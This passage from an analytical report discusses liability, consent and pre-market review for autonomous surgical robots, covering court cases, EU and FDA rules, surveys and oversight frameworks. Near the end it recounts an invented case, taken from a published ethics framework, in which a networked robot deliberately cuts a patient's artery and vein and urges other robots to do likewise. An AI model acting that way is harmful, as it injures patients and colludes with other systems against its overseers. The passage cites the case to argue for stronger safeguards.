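Justice Madsen dissented. She agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, but she thought only the hospital could sue over it. In her view, Taylor's widow, who had already settled with the hospital, was trying to recover from Intuitive for the hospital's mistake in clearing Bildsten to operate. The law firm Morrison Foerster, writing for manufacturers, calls the majority's decision an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow.

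Bildsten controlled the da Vinci's movements himself, so the case doesn't directly address robot autonomy. But its reasoning is at least as strong for a robot that cuts by itself, because the hospital has to decide who is fit to supervise it. If the manufacturer knew that the software often mislabels ducts in inflamed tissue, or that surgeons in its tests took four seconds to stop the robot, the hospital would need that information to decide which patients the robot may operate on and which surgeons may supervise it.

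*Taylor* also shows how an unused override could help a manufacturer. The judges allowed the jury to consider whether Bildsten's negligence was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that cuts off the manufacturer's liability. This defence applies where the manufacturer gave a warning and did not foresee that the user would ignore it. It might cover a surgeon who kept the robot running after a "duct uncertain" alarm, but it poorly fits one whose attention drifted after hundreds of faultless operations, because research on automation has made such lapses easy to foresee.

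### Claims against the manufacturer

A patient who claims the design was defective usually has to identify the defect, and in many states must also show that a safer design was feasible. In the bile duct case, she could argue that the robot should have paused for a new approval when its software changed the target. The kidney robot that Kilmer and colleagues tested already waits for approval before every cut, which would help her show that such a pause is feasible.

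The manufacturer would probably argue that the surgeon was the safeguard. This is convincing if the robot moved slowly and displayed its target clearly. But if the surgeon had only half a second to react, the manufacturer relied on a safeguard that could not work, and the stop button supports a claim of design defect more than it supports the manufacturer's defence.

Hashimoto and colleagues add that a developer may be negligent if it does not test its software on suitable data. It may also be liable for failing to warn that nobody has validated the software for certain patients. A patient who sues over a missing warning has to show that the warning would have made a difference, so the claim probably fails if the surgeon would have used the robot anyway.

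Federal law can end these claims before a jury hears them. Most medical devices in the United States reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer compares its device with one already on sale. Crowell & Moring's *Medical Device Lawsuit Watch* (2008) explains that this process does not bar patients from suing under state law, because it imposes no federal requirements specific to the device. The riskiest devices go through a more rigorous process called premarket approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this approval bars many such claims. Courts still dismiss claims because federal law overrides state law. In September 2026, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a family's claims over a heart device but allowed the family to amend them, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Case Alleging Defective Heart Device Caused Death, Allows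 Amendment* (2026).

If the FDA required premarket approval for a highly autonomous robot, a patient might therefore find it harder to sue its manufacturer than the manufacturer of a simpler robot. The stricter review should make injuries rarer, but it would not help a patient whose bile duct the robot has already cut.

More than one defendant may be at fault. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a bile duct injury that results from two failures by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon. Any one of the three could have prevented the harm by doing its part properly. In *Taylor*, the jury could assign a percentage of fault to each party on the verdict form. If a jury in the bile duct case put 60% on the manufacturer, 25% on the hospital and 15% on the surgeon, their shares of a $1 million award would be $600,000, $250,000 and $150,000. Some states let the patient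 collect the whole sum from one defendant, who must then recover the other defendants' shares from them.

### Lawsuits over AI-guided surgery

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, describes two Texas lawsuits over the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning.

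Marc Dean performed sinus surgery on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Each patient's lawsuit says that the operation injured a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and that she had a stroke. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology, and that Dean had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not confirm the warning.

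Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. Both cases were ongoing in February 2026.

The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries involving TruDi in the roughly three years before the company added AI to it, and has received at least 100 since. The increase is a reason to investigate, but these reports are often incomplete and do not establish causes. The number of operations may also have grown.

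In both operations the machine only provided guidance, and the surgeon moved the instrument. The defendants can therefore argue that Dean should have checked the position another way. The manufacturer in the bile duct case would have a weaker form of this argument, because its robot made the cut.

The Texas cases also show how much liability claims depend on access to evidence. Reuters could not see the surgeon's records because a court order protects them. Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Fort Worth told the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgical tools to try to settle among themselves a dispute about disclosing evidence.

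### Europe's new product liability rules

Patients in the European Union will soon find it easier to claim against the manufacturer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A robot that a hospital began using in 2025 stays under the old rules, though a later update that substantially changes it may bring it under the new ones.

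The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it is built into a machine or sold separately (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, so the patient in the bile duct case could sue the company that wrote the faulty software even if another company built the arms. A faulty update or a missing security update can also make the manufacturer liable for as long as it controls the software (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The manufacturer could therefore be liable even if the robot worked perfectly when it was sold.

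The patient must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

Proving a defect in complex software could cost a patient more than she could hope to win, so the directive makes her case easier to prove. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the robot obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each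 presumption.

Under the directive, if a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer remains liable to the patient for all of it. The surgeon's failure to press the override button would not reduce the patient's compensation, though national law may let the manufacturer recover part of it from the surgeon or hospital.

Manufacturers keep some defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. A manufacturer might invoke it for an error that appeared only in a rare combination of anatomy and lighting, but it would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect, not just that its own tests had missed it.

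Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and not all will be ready. On 4 December, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until a country passes its law, a patient there generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself.

The directive does not cover claims that a surgeon or hospital was negligent. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, so these claims still depend on each country's own law. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses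 the gaps this leaves. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to revive such rules.

### Whom do people blame?

The iRobotSurgeon survey gave members of the public five hypothetical cases in which a patient came to harm and asked who was most responsible. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom et al., 2022) reports 2,191 completed surveys from 78 countries, collected during 2020.

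| Scenario | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| 1. A surgeon operating remotely through a robot cuts a major blood vessel | The surgeon (67.6%) |
| 2. A robotic telescope gives the surgeon wrong information about a vessel, and the surgeon cuts it | The manufacturer (69.6%) |
| 3. A robot puts a screw in the wrong part of the spine, although the surgeon programmed it correctly and supervised | The manufacturer (63.4%) |
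| 4. A robot replaces a hip as planned under supervision, but the patient is left in worse pain | The surgeon (45.6%) |
| 5. A robot using a technique it developed itself cannot manage a complication | The manufacturer (36.7%), then the surgeon (33.4%) and the hospital (23.3%) |

Scenario 3 is closest to the bile duct case because in both, the robot departed from a correct instruction while a surgeon watched. The survey's totals imply that only about 24% of respondents blamed the surgeon. But respondents were not told whether the surgeon could have stopped the robot, and a visible stop button might have changed many answers.

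Jamjoom and colleagues recruited people through social media and a website that paid them $1 each, so the respondents do not represent any country's public. Respondents also had to choose the party "most" responsible, so the survey does not show how many would have preferred to divide the blame. In *Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery*, a survey in Ireland, most consultants, trainees and medical students wanted several parties to share responsibility for complications.

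Surgeons seem ready to accept the blame. Researchers held six online focus groups with 18 surgeons, 11 from the EU and seven from the United States, to discuss imagined bowel operations involving AI. The surgeons accepted responsibility for the outcome, doubted that manufacturers would be held liable, and expected AI to change the standard of care. The researchers recruited this small group through their own networks, so it cannot represent the profession. But surgeons who assume that the manufacturer will never pay may settle claims they could have defended.

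### Is anyone responsible for what a learning robot does?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control how it will behave. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour, so at some point neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. In the bile duct case, no programmer wrote an instruction to cut that duct, and the surgeon did not choose to cut it. On Matthias's view, it may be unfair to blame the programmers or the surgeon.

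One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not predict the particular accident. A manufacturer may not know which patient its robot will injure, but it can measure how often the software mislabels a duct and decide whether that is rare enough to sell the robot. The surgeon decides whether the robot is suitable for each patient. If either decided carelessly, there is someone to blame.

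This reply works best if the software stops learning before the robot reaches patients, because the manufacturer can then test the exact version that will operate on them. It is weaker if the robot keeps learning in the hospital, though regulators can reduce this problem by limiting what may change. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the FDA's predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer specifies the expected updates and how it will retrain the software. A manufacturer that let its robot learn outside such limits would be responsible for that choice.

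Strict liability is another answer, because a manufacturer can owe compensation without being at fault. This largely solves the patient's financial problem, but not the moral problem Matthias raises. If everyone tested, warned, trained and watched with proper care and the robot still cut the duct, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The same can already happen when a careful surgeon operates by hand and the patient suffers a complication. The responsibility gap is therefore real but narrower than Matthias's argument suggests, and much of the apparent gap is a lack of evidence about who made which decision.

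The researcher Madeleine Elish worries about the opposite, that people will blame somebody too readily. Her term "moral crumple zone" compares a human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. A surgeon who had half a second to press a button would be likely to take the blame in this way.

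Jamjoom and colleagues believe their survey supports Elish, because many respondents blamed the surgeon in scenarios 4 and 5, where the robot did most or all of the deciding. But the surgeon in scenario 4 had recommended and supervised the hip replacement, and a surgeon in scenario 5 had referred the patient to the robot. Respondents may have blamed these surgeons for their own decisions rather than for being nearby. In scenarios 2 and 3, where the machine had plainly malfunctioned, most people blamed the manufacturer.

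Jamjoom and colleagues also cite an experiment by Awad and colleagues that supports Elish more directly. When a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made an error, people blamed the human more. Both also err in the bile duct case, where the software makes the first mistake and the surgeon fails to correct it. *Taylor* is a poor example of a crumple zone because Bildsten had disregarded specific advice about which patients to choose.

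The tendency Elish describes is not a legal rule. A court can resist it by comparing how long the surgeon had to intervene with how long a competent surgeon would need, which requires an accurate record of the operation.

### What an event log must record

An event log is the robot's automatic record of what happened and when. For the bile duct case, the important entries might look like this:

| Time | Event |
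|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The surgeon approves a plan that outlines the correct duct |
| 2.1 s | The software moves the outline to the main bile duct, and no alarm sounds |
| 2.4 s | The scissors change course |
| 3.3 s | The scissors cut the duct |
| 3.9 s | The surgeon presses the stop button |
| 4.0 s | The robot stops |

These entries would largely clear the surgeon of negligent supervision. The plan was correct at approval, and the cut came 1.2 seconds after the first sign of the error. The surgeon pressed the button within 1.8 seconds, which was quick but too late. The patient's best claim would be against the manufacturer, whose design let the software change its target without a new approval. If the wrong duct had already been outlined at 0.0 seconds, the case against the surgeon would be much stronger.

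To support conclusions like these, the log has to include the images and outlines on the surgeon's screen, not just the robot's internal data. An entry that reads "plan approved" is almost useless if nobody can reconstruct what the surgeon saw. The log should also record:

- the software version, the plan version and who approved it
- what the software identified in each image, and how certain it was
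- the movements the software commanded and those the instruments actually made
- every alarm, and whether it appeared on the screen or as a sound
- when someone pressed a stop control, when the robot received the signal and when it stopped moving
- who was at the controls, and any handover to another person

All the devices need to share one clock. If the camera's clock were off by half a second, the surgeon's 1.2 seconds could look like 0.7 or 1.7.

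The manufacturer may be a defendant, so it should not hold the only copy of the robot's record of the operation. The robot could send the hospital a sealed copy at the end of each operation, in a form that reveals any later change. Since the hospital may be a defendant too, the patient should be able to get a copy without suing first.

A complete log can show that the surgeon faced the screen but not what the surgeon understood. An expert still has to say whether a competent surgeon would have recognised that it was the wrong duct. Claims against the hospital also depend on training and maintenance records that the robot does not store.

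The log of one operation also cannot show whether the error was foreseeable, so the patient needs the manufacturer's records of earlier operations. These need to include operations in which the software outlined the wrong duct and a surgeon stopped the robot in time. Twenty such near misses would be strong evidence that the manufacturer knew about the fault and was relying on surgeons to catch it.

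## Who reviews such robots before they are used on patients?

A new surgical robot usually needs approval from a research ethics committee before its first trial on people, from a regulator or certifying body before its maker can sell it, and from a hospital before surgeons there can use it. The European Union's AI Act will add rules on human oversight, which will apply to medical devices from August 2028. None of these reviews has to establish that a surgeon who is used to the robot would still stop it in time.

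The kidney robot that Kilmer and colleagues built is a good example to follow through these reviews. It has removed tumours only from gel models, so nobody has yet had to decide whether it may be used on patients.

### The research ethics committee

Americans call a research ethics committee an institutional review board. It needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. The board must find that the researchers have kept the risks as low as a sound study allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given what participants may gain and what researchers may learn.

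The kidney robot would have difficulty meeting the second requirement. Surgeons already remove these tumours by hand, and on the gel models the surgeon was faster than the robot and took out less healthy kidney. A first participant would therefore accept new risks for little personal benefit. The committee would probably want tests on live animals first, because gel does not bleed or move with breathing. The laboratory robot also lacks a single button that stops the arms and turns off the cutting current, and the committee could insist on one.

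The committee can also restrict who takes part, for example by starting the trial with patients who are already due to have a whole kidney removed. The robot would cut out the tumour, and the surgeon would then remove the rest of the kidney. Researchers have tested some tumour-destroying devices in this way. A badly placed cut would do these patients less harm, but it could still cause bleeding or spill cancer cells, and they would spend longer under anaesthetic for other people's benefit.

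In the United States, a trial of a device that could cause serious harm needs approval from both the ethics committee and the FDA. In the European Union, a negative opinion from the ethics committee can also block a trial.

US rules on consent to research go further than the rules on consent to ordinary surgery. Researchers must tell participants which procedures are experimental, what the foreseeable risks and the alternatives are, and whether treatment or compensation is available for injuries. Where relevant, they must also say that some risks are unforeseeable and share important findings that emerge during the trial. Participants can refuse or leave without losing their usual care.

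A surgeon in a trial must tell patients about the robot's role, because that role is what the trial is testing. Once the robot is in routine use, that duty ends and the less certain rules of ordinary consent apply, so later patients may be told less about the robot than trial patients were.

An honest explanation of the kidney robot would include that it has never operated on a living person, that an earlier version cut into three of four model tumours, and that a surgeon will approve every cut. If the team changes the software after a participant has signed, the surgeon should explain the change before the operation, because the participant agreed to a different version.

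### Who may halt the trial

The surgeon can stop the robot during an operation. The ethics committee can stop the whole trial by suspending its approval if researchers break the rules or participants suffer unexpected serious harm, and the FDA can stop it by withdrawing its own approval. Many trials also have an independent group that monitors the results and can recommend stopping.

The sponsor, usually the manufacturer or a university, must end the trial if it concludes that an unexpected problem with the device presents an unreasonable risk. Under US rules it must do so within five working days of reaching that conclusion and within 15 working days of first hearing about the problem. The surgeon has up to ten working days to report such a problem to the sponsor and the committee, and another patient could have the same operation in the meantime.

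The committee can close this gap by agreeing before the trial starts on when to pause it. Since the surgeon may not see that the robot has cut into a tumour, the team should wait for the laboratory's report on each of the first patients before operating on the next. The trial should also pause automatically after any cut into a tumour, so that nobody has to argue about whether the cut was serious enough to stop for.

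### What evidence each stage needs

A group of surgeons and researchers published the IDEAL framework in 2009, because new operations often spread without the kind of testing that drugs undergo. The letters stand for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. A later version added a stage 0 for work before the first patient. For the kidney robot, the stages might look like this:

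| Stage | What happens | What the team would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Preclinical | Tests on models and animals | The robot finds the tumour's edge, copes with bleeding and movement, and stops safely |
| 1. Idea | The first patient or first few | The operation is possible, with a full account of every patient, including failures |
| 2a. Development | A small series, while the team still changes the robot | What the team changed, why, and how each patient fared |
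| 2b. Exploration | More surgeons and hospitals | How long surgeons take to learn it, which patients suit it, and whether a fair comparison is feasible |
| 3. Assessment | A comparison with standard surgery, preferably randomised | Whether patients keep more kidney function and have fewer complications or recurrences |
| 4. Long-term study | Routine use | Rare harms, late recurrences and the effects of software updates |

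Each stage also adds patients, which narrows the uncertainty about the rate of serious harm. If nobody suffers serious harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate falls from 45% after five patients to about 10% after 30 and about 2% after 150.

At every stage, the team should also report each override and each plan the surgeon rejected. Thirty good results are weaker evidence that the robot is safe if the surgeon had to intervene to protect the patient in six of those operations.

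Most research on AI in surgical robots has not got beyond stage 0. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, by Vasey, Lippert and colleagues, reviewed 129 studies published between January 2010 and May 2022, all of them at stage 0. Of these, 116 used simulations or inorganic material such as plastic models, nine used tissue outside the body, and four used live pigs. Three-quarters described software that only assists the surgeon, and two reached level 3. A review of published studies can miss operations already done on patients. Surgeons in Shanghai had carried out the four automatic aortic repairs before the search ended, but their report did not appear until 2025.

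Vasey and colleagues also found no common standards for comparing systems. Studies of more autonomous robots tended to measure how the procedure went, while studies of less autonomous robots reported technical measures of the AI. An ethics committee comparing one study of each kind may not be able to tell which robot is safer.

IDEAL is voluntary, so no team needs permission to move from one stage to the next. It works only if ethics committees, journals and hospitals ask for the evidence. In 2024, an international group published a version for surgical robots that covers them from development to long-term monitoring.

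Stage 2a complicates consent and review because the robot is supposed to change. US rules let a sponsor make some changes in response to what it learns during a trial and notify the FDA within five working days afterwards, provided the changes don't significantly alter the device's design or basic principles of operation. Making the arm move more smoothly would probably qualify, but letting the kidney robot begin a cut without the surgeon's approval should not, however small the change to the code.

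### Three US routes to market

If the trials go well, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell the robot. Most surgical robots take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this. The new device may use different technology, as long as it raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

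The De Novo route is for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. The FDA assesses the risks and decides what controls the device needs. If it grants the request, later devices can use this one as their predicate.

Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for high-risk devices. The manufacturer has to show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, and cannot rely on its similarity to another device.

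Lee and colleagues found that 44 of the 49 surgical robots in their review (90%) went through the FDA's 510(k) pathway and the other five through De Novo. Only 19 robots (39%) had accompanying clinical test data. The share was higher among the more autonomous robots, but clinical tests do not necessarily cover a surgeon taking over after a fault.

A robot's review route shows little about its autonomy. All three level 3 robots were cleared through 510(k), including the one that mills bone while the surgeon watches. Of the five De Novo robots, four are at level 1 and only AquaBeam, the prostate robot, is above it. Six of the seven robots above level 1 (86%) went through 510(k), compared with 38 of the 42 at level 1 (90%). The rates are close because 510(k) depends on whether a similar device, called a predicate, already exists, and a robot that cuts by itself can have one.

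The kidney robot's manufacturer might propose an existing robot as the predicate. The FDA could reject the comparison, because deciding where to cut around a hidden tumour raises questions that a teleoperated robot does not. The agency would then have to choose between De Novo and premarket approval. Lee and colleagues report speculation that the FDA would class level 4 and 5 robots as high risk, but so far it has treated all surgical robots as moderate risk, starting in 1993 with AESOP, an arm that held a camera.

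### Small changes that add up

Suppose a company sells a teleoperated robot for kidney surgery. The second version holds the tumour steady by itself. The third cuts along a line the surgeon has drawn, the fourth proposes the line, and the fifth redraws it during the cut. If the company compares each version only with the one before, the FDA never has to compare the fifth with the first.

This is predicate creep, which Lee and colleagues note other researchers have already identified in surgical robotics. The FDA can break the chain by asking for clinical data or refusing to accept that two versions are equivalent. It has the most reason to do so at the third version, when the surgeon stops holding the cutter. The fifth version also matters, because the surgeon's approval no longer covers the whole cut.

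Lee and colleagues suggest using levels of autonomy to help define which robots count as equivalent. That would catch the third and fourth versions but could miss the fifth, since a level 3 robot may already update its strategy from live images. A better rule would require the manufacturer to provide clinical evidence whenever the software took over generating, selecting, executing or monitoring an action, even if the robot's level stayed the same.

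US law also generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device for conditions it was not approved to treat. A surgeon could therefore use a robot cleared for small kidney tumours on a large one near the main artery. The hospital could forbid this, but the FDA could not.

### Is a robot that decides practising medicine?

The FDA regulates devices, while medical boards and the profession itself oversee how doctors practise. Lee and colleagues report a concern that neither system would clearly cover robots at levels 4 and 5, because the robots' independent decisions could count as practising medicine. They want medical societies to work with regulators and engineers on how to evaluate such robots.

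The problem hardly arises at levels 2 and 3, because the surgeon selects the task or approves the strategy. It does arise if a robot decides by itself to remove more tissue than planned. The FDA can judge whether the robot removes tissue accurately and whether its recommendations improve results. But whether a particular patient should lose the tissue depends partly on what she wants, which device testing cannot show.

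Licensing a surgical robot like a doctor would not be an adequate safeguard. The threat of being questioned by a medical board or having their licence suspended affects how surgeons behave, but a robot has no career to lose. Reviewers would do better to list the decisions that need a doctor's approval and check that the robot cannot make them alone.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

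In the European Union, the manufacturer of a surgical robot needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices against EU law. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight under Article 14. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk use.

Under Article 14, the manufacturer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the kidney robot would have to be able to:

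- understand what the robot can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to trust the machine too much
- interpret what the software shows correctly
- decide not to use the robot, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene or stop the robot with a button or similar control that brings it to a safe state

This comes close to informed override. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which addresses the case of a nurse who sees a problem but isn't allowed to press the button.

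The article sets no response time, so a manufacturer could cite a clear screen, a training course and a working stop button as evidence of oversight, even if the tool could reach a nerve in half a second. A notified body should answer that nobody can oversee such a movement effectively, and require a slower tool or an automatic stop. The word "reverse" also offers little protection in surgery, because a surgeon can reverse a software recommendation but not a cut through an artery.

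Article 14 of the AI Act also does not require the surgeon to approve each step, so a robot that runs continuously while a surgeon watches could comply. The Act requires organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them, but that duty covers a separate list of uses, such as recruitment. It does not cover AI that is high-risk because it belongs to a medical device, so a patient's right to be told about the robot still comes from medical law.

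Some surgical robots may fall outside Article 14. The AI Act does not cover software that only follows rules people have written, and most of the autonomy that Lee and colleagues found relied on closed-loop control, not machine learning. A milling robot could cut bone without anyone holding the tool and still not count as an AI system. The kidney robot probably would count as one, because it uses a trained network to locate the hidden tumour.

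### When Article 14 reaches surgical robots

Article 14 of the AI Act does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment to the Act in force since July 2026, postpones the high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

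Many robots will be exempt even then. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before that date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, which may matter to publicly run hospitals. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to sell early and then avoid changing the design. A company that wanted to add a much better override in 2029 might have to make the whole robot meet the new requirements.

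The AI Act's rules could also become weaker before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where manufacturers can follow existing product law instead of certain requirements of the Act, which may include Article 14 on human oversight. It can allow this only where the product law protects people at least as well.

A proposal of 16 December 2025 to simplify the law on medical devices would make a larger change (European Parliament, 2025). Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* reports that it would move devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission would have to bring in specific requirements by separate legislation. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery to that part of the Act but left medical devices where they were. The Parliament's public health committee has adopted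 its position on the reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, but this does not change the law.

### The hospital's decision

Even after a robot is fully certified, a hospital must decide whether to buy it, who may operate it, on which patients, and after how much training. This is the last review before routine use, and the only one that can take account of the particular surgeons and operating room. SAGES has set out what hospitals should check before they adopt surgical AI.

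Hassan, Coert and colleagues (2026) offer a longer checklist in *Governance Framework for Safe and Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*. They drew themes from 80 articles and put candidate items to an expert panel over several rounds of a modified Delphi process, in which experts rate each item, see how the group responded and rate it again. The final checklist has 19 items on four themes: technical design, use in practice and human factors, ethics and safety, and bias.

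A Delphi consensus records what experts agree on, and how much weight it deserves depends on who the experts are and how much agreement an item needs. With ten panellists and a 70% threshold, for instance, an item would be accepted even if three panellists objected. Expert agreement does not establish that hospitals using the list harm fewer patients, which would require comparing them with hospitals that don't use it.

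The framework covers software that helps clinicians make decisions, not robots that carry them out. A hospital could still use the framework to ask whether the kidney robot's developers trained the robot on patients like the hospital's own. The hospital would need to add questions about stopping the robot, removing its instruments and finishing the operation by hand.

*The Bot is Up!* (Jones and Bramstedt, 2026) sets out a framework for robots called HOT-Bot, written mainly for developers. HOT stands for humane, oversight and transparency. Under the framework, the surgeon must be able to override or stop the robot at all times, and the product label must state that a human has to stay involved. Consent forms should disclose the AI and its risks, and a robot that is uncertain should alert the surgeon. For now, Jones and Bramstedt would not allow fully autonomous surgery.

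Two invented cases illustrate the framework. In the first, a level 4 robot misses a treatable cancer next to where it is operating. The surgeon is not involved at the time, and nobody has told the patient about the robot. In the second, a level 5 robot connected to the internet deliberately cuts the main artery and vein to the leg during a hernia repair. It encourages other robots to do the same, which could affect more than 50,000 patients.

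The power to override the robot would not prevent the harm in either case. In the first, the robot made no wrong movement, and the patient needed a surgeon who was looking at the surrounding tissue. In the second, thousands of surgeons would each have only a moment to react before the cut. Requiring the surgeon to approve each cut would protect patients better, as would disconnecting the robots from one another during surgery. Jones and Bramstedt describe HOT-Bot as an ethical scaffold and leave the engineering to developers, but a power to override "at all times" offers little assurance until someone works out how much time the surgeon has to react.

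HOT-Bot also leaves ultimate accountability with the surgeon and makes no exception for errors that happen too fast to stop. This would suit manufacturers. Bramstedt works for the drug and diagnostics company Roche and owns its stock, and Jones is a paid member of Roche's ethics advisory group. They declare these interests, which do not make their argument wrong.

Surgeons' organisations could turn such proposals into standards that hospitals have to meet. Jacobs (2026) calls for this in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, published in the American College of Surgeons' magazine. He argues that AI needs an effort comparable to the college's earlier work with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. He also argues that patients must understand who or what is operating and who is accountable if something goes wrong. The article carries a disclaimer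 that these opinions are his own and not necessarily the college's.

Jacobs also writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached level 4 and that robots have removed gallbladders autonomously. But Lee and colleagues found no level 4 robot among those the FDA had cleared, and SRT-H performed its gallbladder procedures on pig organs outside the body. A hospital committee that accepted Jacobs's claims might think the technology is more proven than it is.

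Money can also distort the hospital's decision. Jacobs notes that a surgical robot often costs more than $1 million, and cites a 2026 study that found an association between industry payments to surgeons and greater use of robots. The payments may not have caused the greater use, since companies may pay surgeons who already like their products. A hospital should still keep anyone who receives such payments from voting on the purchase. Once the hospital has bought a robot, it has a financial reason to keep using it, so it should decide before the purchase which results would make it stop.

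### What each review checks

| Review | Consent | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee | Reads the consent form and can require changes, but only for the trial | Can demand tests of the stop controls and set rules for pausing the trial |
| FDA | Reviews the manufacturer's labelling, not what surgeons tell patients in routine use | Reviews engineering evidence and, for many devices, tests with users |
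| EU certification, with Article 14 from August 2028 | Does not review the surgeon's conversation with the patient | Checks that a person can understand, disregard and stop the system |
| Hospital | Can require its surgeons to mention the robot | Decides who may supervise, who may press the button and how often they practise |

The FDA's user tests come closest to checking informed override. Its guidance recommends that at least 15 people from each user group carry out the critical tasks in realistic conditions. But people in a test expect trouble, and none of the reviews in the table is required to test whether a surgeon who has watched 300 faultless operations would notice a fault in the 301st. A hospital could test this by introducing the simulated faults in its training without warning, and could withdraw permission from surgeons who respond too slowly.

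None of these reviewers has to check what the patient understood. An ethics committee can approve a clear consent form, but a nervous patient may still sign it without reading it.

The reviews also leave a gap when the robot's software is updated. The regulator may accept an update as minor and the hospital may install it overnight, while a patient who consented last week still expects the old version. The hospital should assign someone to check whether an update changes what the robot does without the surgeon, and to tell patients who have already consented.

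### Does more review delay useful robots?

Lee and colleagues warn that premarket approval takes more time and money than the other routes. It could slow the development of highly autonomous robots, keep out smaller companies, and leave specialties with few patients further behind. In Europe, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment mostly provided more time without fixing this. MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, regrets in its *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* that manufacturers will face parallel requirements under the AI Act and device law. The Parliament had supported a single route, but the Council's position prevailed.

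The European Parliament and Council reply in the amendment that the AI Act and device law cover different risks. The AI Act deals with problems such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness, which manufacturers can assess within the procedures they already follow for device law. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on how to do so. Jones and Bramstedt add that ethical review helps innovation if it happens while developers still have several designs to choose from. This is persuasive for features like the kidney robot's stop button, which is easier to redesign in the laboratory than after a trial.

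Neither reply removes the harm that delay can cause. Suppose 10,000 patients a year have an operation, 3% of them suffer a serious complication, and a robot would reduce this to 2%. Each year of delay would then lead to 100 avoidable complications. If the robot would instead raise the rate to 4%, each year of premature use would cause 100 extra complications. Until there is enough evidence, nobody knows whether the robot would lower or raise the rate.

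A longer review might not reveal the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%, researchers would need about 5,300 patients in each group, far more than a trial of a new robot is likely to recruit. Regulators could therefore keep the pre-sale review short and focus it on what a small study can show, such as whether surgeons catch faults in time. In return, every hospital using the robot would have to report complications and overrides to a shared register, and the regulator would need the power to withdraw the robot if the results were poor.
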